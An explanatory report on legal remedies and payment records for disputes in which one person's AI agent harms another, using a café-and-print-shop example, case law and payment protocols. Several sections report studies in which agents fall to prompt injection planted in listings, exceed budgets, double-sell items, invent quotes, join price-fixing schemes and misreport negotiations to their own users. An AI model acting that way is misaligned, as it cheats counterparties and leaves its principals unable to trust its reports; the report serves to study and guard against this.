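# Dispute resolution and remedies when one person's AI agent harms another person

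## How can one person's AI agent harm someone else?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering or paying, towards a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot, which stops once it has answered a question, an agent keeps going. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as software that plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. People and firms now use agents to buy, sell, negotiate and change records, and some of these dealings leave the person on the other side worse off. Dispute resolution covers the ways that person can complain and get an answer, from a form on a website to a judgment in court. A remedy is the cancellation, refund, repair or compensation that the injured person can obtain as a result.

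Take Ana, who runs a café, and Ben, who runs a print shop. Ana's agent buys 40 printed aprons from Ben's agent for $400, for delivery by Friday. Ana and Ben are the principals, the people for whom the agents act. Each is also the other's counterparty, the person on the other side of the transaction. Neither of them wrote the software. Ana's agent comes from one company and Ben's from another, and each company is an agent provider, the firm that builds or runs the agent a principal uses. Suppose the deal goes wrong in one of these ways:

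- Case A: Ben's agent promised Friday, a date the shop could not meet.
- Case B: Ana's agent ordered 400 aprons for $4,000, and Ben printed them.
- Case C: Ben's agent had access to Ana's stock system to check sizes, and while connected it deleted customer records. Restoring them cost $2,500.

### Who deals with whom

The vocabulary comes from the law of agency, where one person agrees to act for another and under that person's control, and it only partly fits software. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent owes it. Software has no money of its own, so some person or firm must cover the $50, and contract and liability law determine which one.

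Ana's relationship with the provider of her own agent can go wrong without any fault on Ben's side. Riedl and Desai cite a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They also describe a hypothetical that would be harder to catch, because the user may never learn that a lower price existed. In it, a user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but picks the more expensive one because its provider has an arrangement with that seller.

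There is a sale between Ana and Ben, but neither has a contract with the other's provider. Ben cannot see what Ana told her agent to do, and he may not even know that she is the buyer. Riedl and Desai point out that computer scientists have mostly neglected this problem, while agency law has rules for it because a third party needs to know whose agent it is dealing with.

The harm can also fall on people who never dealt with either party. In one test in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a restaurant's listing falsely claimed that health officials had closed a named rival over an E. coli outbreak. A rival in that position has made no sale or agreement, so it has no payment to dispute, and it may never find out why its orders fell. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that when agents interact across organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's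 controls can reach.

### Kinds of harm

False or misleading statements are the simplest kind of harm. In another real case that Riedl and Desai cite, an airline's chatbot authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Case A begins as a false statement and becomes non-delivery on Friday, when no aprons arrive. Defective work, such as aprons that arrive with the café's name misspelt, belongs with non-delivery.

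In case B, nobody lied and Ben delivered exactly what the agent ordered, but no human wanted the order. An unintended order is a different problem from a broken promise because, whoever ends up paying, there are 360 surplus aprons with a café's name on them.

Ana can also end up paying more because Ben's agent bargains better than hers. Whether this counts as harm is debatable, since good hagglers have always done better than bad ones. The argument for counting it is that Ana may not know her agent is weaker.

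Manipulating an agent through hostile input is harder to defend as ordinary business. Agents read text that other people write, so a seller can plant sentences in a product description that look like instructions to the buyer's agent, which is called prompt injection. These attacks can also spread between agents. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of how well agents bargain for their users, describes earlier work in which one malicious message passed through a network of agents and led them to disclose private data.

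An agent can damage another person's data or systems, as in case C, even if the sale goes well and the aprons arrive on time and without defects. The trading experiments below provide little evidence about this kind of harm, because their agents could post, message, make offers and pay, but had no access to a counterparty's computers.

### What happened when agents traded

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller's agent had the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent had the budget. They had at most 30 rounds to agree.

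To measure the financial effect of mismatched agents, the researchers used negotiations with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as a baseline, then replaced one side's agent with a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 1 to 2% more. Sellers with a weaker agent received 9.5% less on average, and 14.13% less in the worst pairing, where GPT-3.5 was selling. These figures come from 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, with an average payment above $1.4 million, so they mostly describe expensive property and may not hold for cheaper goods.

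Some agents also disobeyed clear instructions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its user's budget at a rate of 11.76%, compared with 1.69% for DeepSeek-R1. In other negotiations, a buyer's agent revealed a generous budget early on, the seller's agent raised its price towards it, and the buyer's agent agreed to pay more than the retail price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and their belongings. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and an agent running on its model Claude. Claude interviewed each person about what to sell and buy, and the agents then traded on the office messaging system without anyone approving the deals. In the market whose trades the staff carried out, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that left an employee with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

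Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. The volunteers were colleagues in a friendly market, whereas firms in real commerce have stronger reasons to exploit such an advantage.

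Newer models have not closed the gap between closing a deal and getting a good one. In *SocialReasoning-Bench*, Microsoft scored buyers' agents by the share of the available value they won:

score = (most the buyer would pay − price) ÷ (most the buyer would pay − least the seller would take)

If Ana would pay up to $480 and Ben would accept as little as $320, a price of $400 scores 0.5. Deals almost always closed, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all averaged scores at or near zero, meaning they paid close to the most their users would accept. In roughly 90% of tasks, these three followed a sensible bargaining procedure and still got a poor price, so carelessness does not explain the result. The set-up was hard on buyers, though, because the seller always spoke first and opened above the buyer's limit.

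An AI agent can do worse against a specialised opponent. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament in which nine language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, negotiated freight prices against purpose-built programs. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs by a significant margin and won none. The largest commercial models might do better, but a small business using a general-purpose assistant could well face such a program.

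Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents, and found that the customers' agents seldom compared offers. They took the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business to respond an advantage of 10 to 30 times. The team then had some businesses cheat by inventing awards or reviews, or by planting instructions for the customers' agents. Planted instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or on one of two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Susceptibility therefore depends heavily on the model, and someone who picks a cheap agent may be more exposed to this manipulation as well as to worse prices.

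Agents can also misbehave without anyone attacking them. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents for 30 days, then let five models take over 20 of the agents for another week. The instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. Even so, in 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals, both sides confirmed completion although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. All five models promised one item to several buyers, much as Ben's agent promised a Friday that the shop did not have available. Deadlines and sales targets raised the number of such attempts from 71 to 107. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share of bad deals rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The simulated platform did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer.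 A checkout that did so would presumably prevent many of the double promises.

Outright falsehoods to the other party were rarer in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven bargaining games. Untrue statements, invented urgency or promises outside the agreed subject appeared in 2.6% of runs when the agent worked alone and 5.5% when it could consult a simulated user. One agent threatened to go to other buyers when the game had none. This behaviour was essentially uncorrelated with better payouts, so most of it looks like error, though an error can still harm the person it misleads.

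AI agents may behave worse when they have stronger commercial incentives. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in charge of a simulated vending business with rivals. The model made up competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, joined schemes to coordinate prices, and broke 11 truces with its rivals.

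### Whether the losing side noticed

In the only trial that could ask real people, participants mostly did not notice the disadvantage of having a weaker agent. Anthropic asked staff to rate the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced. Deals by the stronger model averaged 4.05 and deals by the weaker one 4.06. The staff had seen the results of all four markets but did not know which model had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that chance could easily produce. A difference of a couple of dollars on a second-hand lamp is easy to miss, and nobody has run the same survey with larger sums.

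The simulations involved no people who lost out and could be questioned, but they show how a loss could stay hidden. A user who leaves everything to an agent knows mainly what the agent reports about the deal. Pan and colleagues found that agents misreported the negotiation to their user in about 13% of runs, for instance by giving the wrong figure for the other side's offer. The rate of any misconduct towards the user ranged from 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

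In *BazaarBench*, the buyers' agents confirmed all 141 bad sales under ordinary instructions. In 137 of them, the agent had inspected the item first, but the simulated inspection only returned the quality value stored with the listing. A person who went to collect a tablet would notice that it was missing, so Wang and colleagues, in a separate count, treat those 137 sales as ones that a human buyer would have refused. Buyers are therefore likely to discover missing goods, but they may never discover that they overpaid, which is a problem for accountability as well as for the buyers themselves.

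### What a remedy has to do

Any system of remedies has three tasks: to receive a complaint, to reverse what can be reversed, and to compensate for the rest.

To handle a complaint, someone has to identify the transaction and the people behind the agents, hear both sides, and have the power to act on the result. A complaint that reaches only the seller's own agent may go unresolved. TechRepublic reports that in the vending contest, Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six runs.

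Reversal puts the parties back where they were. In case A, Ana can cancel the late order and get her $400 back, and if Ben has not started printing, that settles most of the dispute. Reversal can't fully work in case B because the aprons are already printed. A bank or platform could return the $4,000 to Ana, but the refund would move the loss from her to Ben, who printed what was ordered.

Compensation covers losses that reversal doesn't undo. In case A, that might be the extra cost of getting aprons elsewhere by Friday. In case C, it is nearly all of the loss, because Ana could get back the whole $400 for the aprons and still need $2,500 to restore her records.

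## Who is bound by what an agent agreed to?

Ana cannot get compensation from her own agent or Ben's, because a court cannot order software to pay. US law does not treat software as a legal person, as the payments news site PYMNTS explains in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so an agent cannot own property, owe a debt or pay damages. A court therefore has to link the agent's actions to a person or company, which lawyers call attribution. In cases A and B, attribution determines whether Ben promised Friday and whether Ana ordered 400 aprons.

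### Authority in agency law

When a human agent makes a deal for someone else, the principal, the deal binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the job requires. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier if the principal did not name one.

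Apparent authority depends on what the other party could see. Suppose Ana has a human assistant who regularly orders supplies from Ben. If Ana's own conduct leads Ben to reasonably believe that the assistant may place orders, an order binds her even if it exceeds a limit she set privately. Ben cannot see that limit, so the law puts the risk on Ana, who can then claim her loss from the assistant.

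Both doctrines assume that the agent is a legal person who has consented to the role. Software cannot consent, and it loses nothing if it exceeds its authority. Courts can borrow the rules on authority by analogy, but the statutes on electronic contracts mostly treat the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

The choice between the two approaches matters in case B. If the agent is a tool, the order counts as if Ana had typed it herself, and she needs the law of mistake to get out of it. Under agency law, the first question is whether the agent had authority to order 400. If Ana had told it to buy 40, it had no actual authority for the rest, and Ben would have to point to something she did that made the order look authorised. Letting the agent order in the café's name might be enough for an ordinary purchase. It would help Ben less if the order was ten times the café's usual quantity, and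 not at all if her agent had shown him a $500 limit.

### Contracts between programs in US law

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws took the tool approach in its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every US state except New York has adopted it, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act applies when both sides have agreed, in words or by conduct, to deal electronically.

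An "electronic agent" in the Act is a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a human reviewing it. Section 9 attributes a record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comments the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or what terms they reached, so neither Ana nor Ben can escape a deal merely because no human read it. According to the comments, the intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine.

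The drafters were thinking of a car maker's computer that orders parts according to preset rules. They assumed such a program could act only within its programming. But they also foresaw software that might learn and write its own instructions, and left courts room to adapt the definition.

Some scholars think adapting the definition is not enough for language models. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On that view, Ana might not be bound if she told her agent to "get some aprons for the staff". This view is hard to reconcile with section 14, which does not require anyone to know the terms. It would also leave Ben without a contract whenever a customer he has never met gave her software vague instructions.

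### Does the error defence reach two machines?

Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly tell the other side, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. A seller cannot remove this right by contract, but can avoid such reversals by adding a confirmation screen. If Ana had typed 400 instead of 40 on Ben's automated order page, and nothing asked her to confirm, she could send the aprons back unused and owe nothing.

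In case B, though, Ana's agent, not Ana, dealt with Ben's agent and made the error. She could argue that if the Act treats her agent's actions as hers, its error is hers too. The official comments contradict this. They limit the defence to errors that individuals make and classify an electronic agent's error as a "system error", which other rules govern. But the comments are guidance, not part of the statute, and they address a dealing between one human and one machine, so a court might be persuaded to read the section more broadly.

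Even then, Ben would have a good answer if his agent had asked hers to confirm 400 aprons and hers had agreed. That would count as an opportunity to correct the error, although it would be useless if the same faulty agent answered the question. If the café is a company, it cannot use the defence at all, because only individuals can.

Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors, as the comments confirm. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. In the comments' example, which is close to case B, a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets and the buyer's own system turns it into 1,000. So if Ana and Ben had agreed that Ben's agent would query any order above 100 pieces, and Ana's side followed the procedure but Ben's agent did not,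 she could cancel the order. Two agents that meet for the first time are unlikely to have such an agreement, and without one, the general law of mistake applies.

### The UNCITRAL model law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts rules for international trade, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a template with no force until a state enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to all states that December, but UNCITRAL's accompanying guide (2025) lists no state that has enacted it. Ana and Ben should assume that their ordinary national law applies.

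The template suits present-day agents better than the US Act does. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input. Its drafters also had in mind systems that outside companies run and the contracting parties barely control. Under Article 7, whose action it is depends on the procedure the parties agreed to, for instance in the rules of a platform they both use. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who used the system to take it. To identify that person, a court can look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Nobody can deny attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

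Article 8 deals with the unexpected results, but it is optional, and a state can enact the rest without it. It stops Ben from relying on an action by Ana's agent if two conditions hold:

- Ana could not reasonably have expected the action.
- Ben knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

The second condition will usually be the harder one for Ana. A chain of cafés might well order 400 aprons, but the order is strange if Ben has supplied this café for years and knows it has eight staff. If Ana's agent mentioned the eight staff to Ben's agent while they were bargaining, and Ben never saw it, it is unclear whether Ben counts as knowing it. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when a system acts for them, but left the matter to judges.

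UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces, but it lets the parties agree to divide that risk differently. Standard clauses for dividing the risk are still at an early stage. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft written for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it.

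### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The leading decision on mistake in contracts made by machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program had placed most of the orders that kept the market going, so the number of available offers fell. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

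The best price on offer was B2C2's. Its director and programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, so that it would still have a price to use if the market emptied. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

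B2C2 won by four judges to one. The majority held that nobody had made a mistake about the price, because both programs had done what their designers built them to do. The customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, and that assumption was not a term of their contract with B2C2.

The majority then considered what would follow if that mistake did count. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or should have known of it and behaved unconscionably. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened, so the court looked at what Boonen knew, from the time he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. It asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he set it to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly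 wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and the appeal court agreed.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. In his view, the majority's approach required Boonen either to foresee these particular trades or to believe that every trade at his price would be a mistake. Mance asked instead what a human trader would have thought on seeing the trades. There was good evidence of this, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have let the trades be undone because both sides recognised a fundamental mistake as soon as they looked, nobody had yet suffered from relying on the trades, no outsider had acquired rights, and reversal was easy.

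*Quoine* is a less certain guide to language-model agents, since the majority relied on the fact that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. The court looked at what the programmer knew, and an engineer at Ben's provider has no view on how many aprons a café needs. But the court also counted what the person running the program learns before the contract forms, and here that person is Ben. If he set his agent to accept any order, however implausible, in the hope of profiting from other people's errors, this should count against him.

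The decision also bears on whether a platform can reverse bad deals. Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible, and the court found no clause that allowed Quoine to cancel them. A platform that reverses a trade without a clear right may have to compensate the side that loses from the reversal.

### A business and its chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, concerns the airline chatbot that Riedl and Desai mention. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. A page linked from the same answer ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

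The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and carelessly made, that relying on it was reasonable, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

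A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly, invoking its contract terms without producing them. A company with a prominent, well-drafted warning about its chatbot could do better, but the basic principle that a business is responsible for its own software is unlikely to change.

Later developments support that point. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that the person who directs an AI agent to enter a password-protected website is the one responsible. The ruling concerns website access, not contracts, but it follows the same logic as article 7 of the model law.

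An agent's developer can also be its user. PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI after 700 of its test agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. None of these disputes is about a contract between two language-model agents, so cases A and B still depend on the older rules.

### The Friday promise and the 400 aprons

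In case A, Ben's agent was working for Ben, so its promise is his. If delivery on Friday was a term of the deal, Ben has broken the contract, and Ana does not need to prove that anyone was careless. If the date was only a statement that persuaded her to buy, she can usually cancel for misrepresentation, and claim her loss if Ben failed to take reasonable care over what his agent told customers. Unlike Moffatt, who had read the chatbot's answer, Ana never read the statement, but that should not defeat her claim. If her agent's acts bind her, she should also be able to rely on its reasons for choosing Ben, provided she can prove that the date was one of them.

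Case B is worse for Ana. If nothing about the order should have made Ben suspicious, she most likely owes him $4,000, and he may keep the money even though she wanted 40 aprons. She has a good chance of cancelling if Ben noticed the error, or should have, before the agents closed the deal. She also has a good chance if Ben caused the error, for example by planting instructions in his product listing.

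Suppose Ana notices the order an hour later, before Ben has cut any fabric. On the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, the contract already exists and what Ben learns afterwards cannot undo it. Mance's approach would probably let her cancel. Even under the majority's rule, cancelling quickly would save her money, because a seller generally cannot carry on with unwanted work and then charge for it. Ben could claim his lost profit and any costs so far, which should be well below $4,000.

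Whether Ana's bank would return the money is a separate question under payment law. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong filter at double the price. The firm says the purchase may still count as authorised because the consumer gave the agent access.

### Recovering the loss from the provider

A human assistant who ordered 400 aprons instead of 40 could owe Ana the extra $3,600. If an AI agent made the same mistake, she would have to seek the money from its provider. The model law does not affect that claim, because UNCITRAL deliberately left claims against companies that supply these systems to other law.

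Ana's main obstacle is the contract she accepted when she signed up. Software providers commonly supply their product "as is", make the user responsible for checking what it does, exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid over some recent period. If Ana pays $20 a month and the cap is a year's fees, she can recover at most $240 of her $3,600 loss. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses, particularly against consumers or where the provider acted fraudulently, but Ana would have less protection because she bought the service for a business. She might also claim in negligence or product liability, though the contract may limit some of those claims too.

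She would have a better argument if Ben had paid the provider to steer orders to him. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and may not profit from the position at the principal's expense. It is unsettled whether a company that supplies an AI agent owes its users the same duty.

### Should a machine's error bind its user?

One argument for holding Ana to the order is that Ben cannot see her instructions or test her software, while she chose the agent and could have set a spending limit or asked to approve large orders. If principals could cancel whenever an agent erred, they could also blame the agent for any purchase they came to regret, and sellers would have to delay work or raise prices to cover the risk. The majority in *Quoine* added that traders who agree to let programs deal for them have given up the chance to check each deal before it is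 made. Cancelling a sale can also disrupt later ones if the goods have already been resold.

The argument for relief is that Ana has less control than this suggests. A car maker in 1999 wrote the rules its ordering computer followed, but Ana cannot inspect or predict a language model in the same way. She approved a task and perhaps a budget. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) opens with a similar case, in which someone tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 without approving every choice it makes. Strictly binding people to what their agents agreed to also rewards sellers who learn how to trigger errors in other people's agents, and it may be hard to prove that a seller did so on purpose.

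Mance's conditions are a reasonable compromise. If Ana reports an obvious error before Ben has started work or turned away other customers, cancelling the order costs him little beyond a profit he had no good reason to expect. Once he has printed 400 aprons, it is fairer for Ana to bear the loss than for Ben, who did what her agent asked.

Ben can reduce the risk by asking for confirmation of unusual orders, as section 10 already encourages sellers to do for human customers. The question has to reach Ana herself, because the agent that ordered 400 aprons would probably confirm the order. The Legal Context Protocol, the standard that PYMNTS describes, holds higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

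## What records can show what went wrong?

Ana and Ben can rely on the rules about authority and mistake only if they can prove what happened. Neither of them was watching when their agents made the deal, so a bank, platform or court that decides the dispute depends largely on what the software recorded. It has to work out:

- Which agent acted? Ana's agent may have passed the job to another company's agent.
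- Whom did the agent act for? Ben may have seen only an account name.
- What authority did it have? In case B, Ana might have allowed exactly 40 aprons, or any number up to a spending limit.
- What did each side say? In case A, Ben's agent might have promised Friday or only called it likely.
- What did the seller deliver, and when?
- What caused the loss? In case C, one of Ana's staff might have deleted the customer records that same afternoon.

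Payment companies have focused mostly on authority, because they have to decide whether to let a payment through. Nishant Kaushik is chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes standards for secure logins. He says resolving a dispute requires knowing what the user authorised, what the agent was free to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A record could establish all three without showing whether any aprons arrived.

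### Signatures and chained logs

Most of these records rely on digital signatures. Ben's system holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a signature from the text of a message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. If Ben's system signed an offer of 40 aprons for delivery on Friday 12 June, Ben can't later claim that the offer was for Monday. But the signature only proves that someone used Ben's key, and that could have been a thief.

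A signature protects one message, while a hash-chained log can protect a whole sequence of events. Each entry in the log has a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry also changes the hashes that follow.

A toy version needs only arithmetic. Start from 0. For each entry, multiply the previous code by 3, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the aprons are late and Ben changes the promised date in his log from the 12th to the 15th:

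| Entry | Number in the entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Price in dollars | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Delivery date in June | 12, changed to 15 | 72 | 75 |
| Acceptance | 1 | 17 | 26 |

If Ben changes only the date, the code next to it no longer matches. If he recalculates the later codes as well, his log looks consistent, but its final code is now 26. Ana's agent saved the original final code, 17, when the deal closed, so she can show that somebody altered the log. If the only copy of that code were under Ben's control, he could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

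The toy rule would miss some changes, such as a price of $500 instead of $400, because it keeps only two digits. Real hash functions produce codes so long that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same code. But a chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

### How a mandate works in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses both techniques to record what a principal has allowed an agent to buy. It stores this permission in signed, machine-readable records called mandates. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes three mandates from the protocol's launch in September 2025, which were an intent mandate for the request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate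 covers how it may pay. Each is "open" while it only sets limits and "closed" once it refers to a particular purchase.

Suppose Ana wants her agent to buy the aprons while she serves customers:

1. Her agent turns the request into limits, such as 40 aprons from Ben's shop for at most $500, and writes them into two open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows Ana the limits. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
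3. The agent shops. Ben's system sends it a signed checkout that lists the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which both contain the hash of Ben's checkout.
5. The company that holds Ana's card details checks the closed Payment Mandate against her limits and releases a payment token.
6. Ben's system checks the closed Checkout Mandate against its own checkout and Ana's limits, then asks for payment.
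7. Ben's payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout. The processor and Ben's system each return a signed receipt.

If Ana stays at the screen, she approves the final checkout herself, and her signature replaces the agent's. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the checkout, mandates and receipts belong together. Under AP2, these records then serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

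This would help a great deal in case B. If Ana's limits said 40 aprons and $500, an order for 400 at $4,000 should fail at both step 5 and step 6. If it went through anyway, the record would show that somebody skipped a check. But if her agent wrote 400 into the mandate and Ana approved the screen without reading it, the same record would support Ben. A seller's system can also send a doubtful order back for the user's own approval.

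The mandates help less in Case A. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two kinds of limit for a checkout, one on sellers and one on items, and neither covers a delivery date. Developers can add new kinds of limit, and Ben's system could write the date into its signed checkout. But if the agents mentioned Friday only while bargaining, the mandates would not contain the promise. The mandates do not help in Case C, because a mandate to buy aprons does not record what Ben's agent did inside Ana's stock system.

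The mandate's value as evidence also depends on whose key signed it. AP2 allows an agent provider to sign with its own key after its app has obtained the user's approval. That signature may be good enough evidence of Ana's approval in a dispute between Ana and Ben. If Ana is claiming against the provider, however, it is only the provider's own statement that she agreed.

AP2's names and rules could change again. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the alliance would take over ownership. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now writing specifications for purchases by agents, and it will evaluate AP2 and develop it further, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

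### What the other payment companies record

Mastercard's equivalent, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), was developed with Google and is also with the FIDO Alliance. It is a draft format with three signed layers. The first links a cardholder to a key on their device and lasts about a year. The second sets the cardholder's limits for an agent and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The third, signed by the agent, covers the purchase and lasts about five minutes. Software can check the amount and the seller against the limits, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only as context, so an agent that bought the right number of aprons in the wrong colour could pass every automatic check.

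In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), promises an audit trail that lets everyone resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". But the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, as does AP2.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly identifies agents. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature to tell the agent from a malicious bot, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the agent can also state whether it wants to browse or buy, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and how it will pay. In an example from Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, the signature expires after an hour and includes a one-time value, so that nobody can copy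 the request and send it again. A record of such a request would show that Ana's agent visited Ben's shop. An investigator would need the purchase instructions that customers approve in a separate Visa service to find out what she allowed it to buy.

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, limit spending with a shared payment token, which lets a seller charge a customer without seeing the card number. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* shows a token that one seller can use for up to $10 within 24 hours. A $500 cap would have blocked the $4,000 order in case B, and Ana would not have had to prove afterwards that the order was wrong. But the token has no dedicated field for the goods, so it would not show whether she wanted 40 aprons or 50.

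All of this is harder when a permission covers several purchases. If Ana lets her agent spend up to $500 a month across many shops, Ben cannot tell how much it has already spent. In September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for card payments, released a draft framework for a shared service that would track such permissions before, during and after each purchase.

### Valid signatures on a useless ticket

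Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a flight to a trade fair, arriving by Thursday evening, with at most one stop and for no more than $600. The agent buys two separate tickets for $580 in total. Ana has 40 minutes between the flights to collect her suitcase and check it in again at another terminal. She will almost certainly miss the second flight, and the second airline has no duty to rebook her.

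The booking meets every instruction, and the mandates, hashes and receipts all match. These records prove that Ana authorised a purchase of this kind and that it took place, but not that she wanted this ticket. She never mentioned connection times because any human assistant would have known that she needed to catch the second plane.

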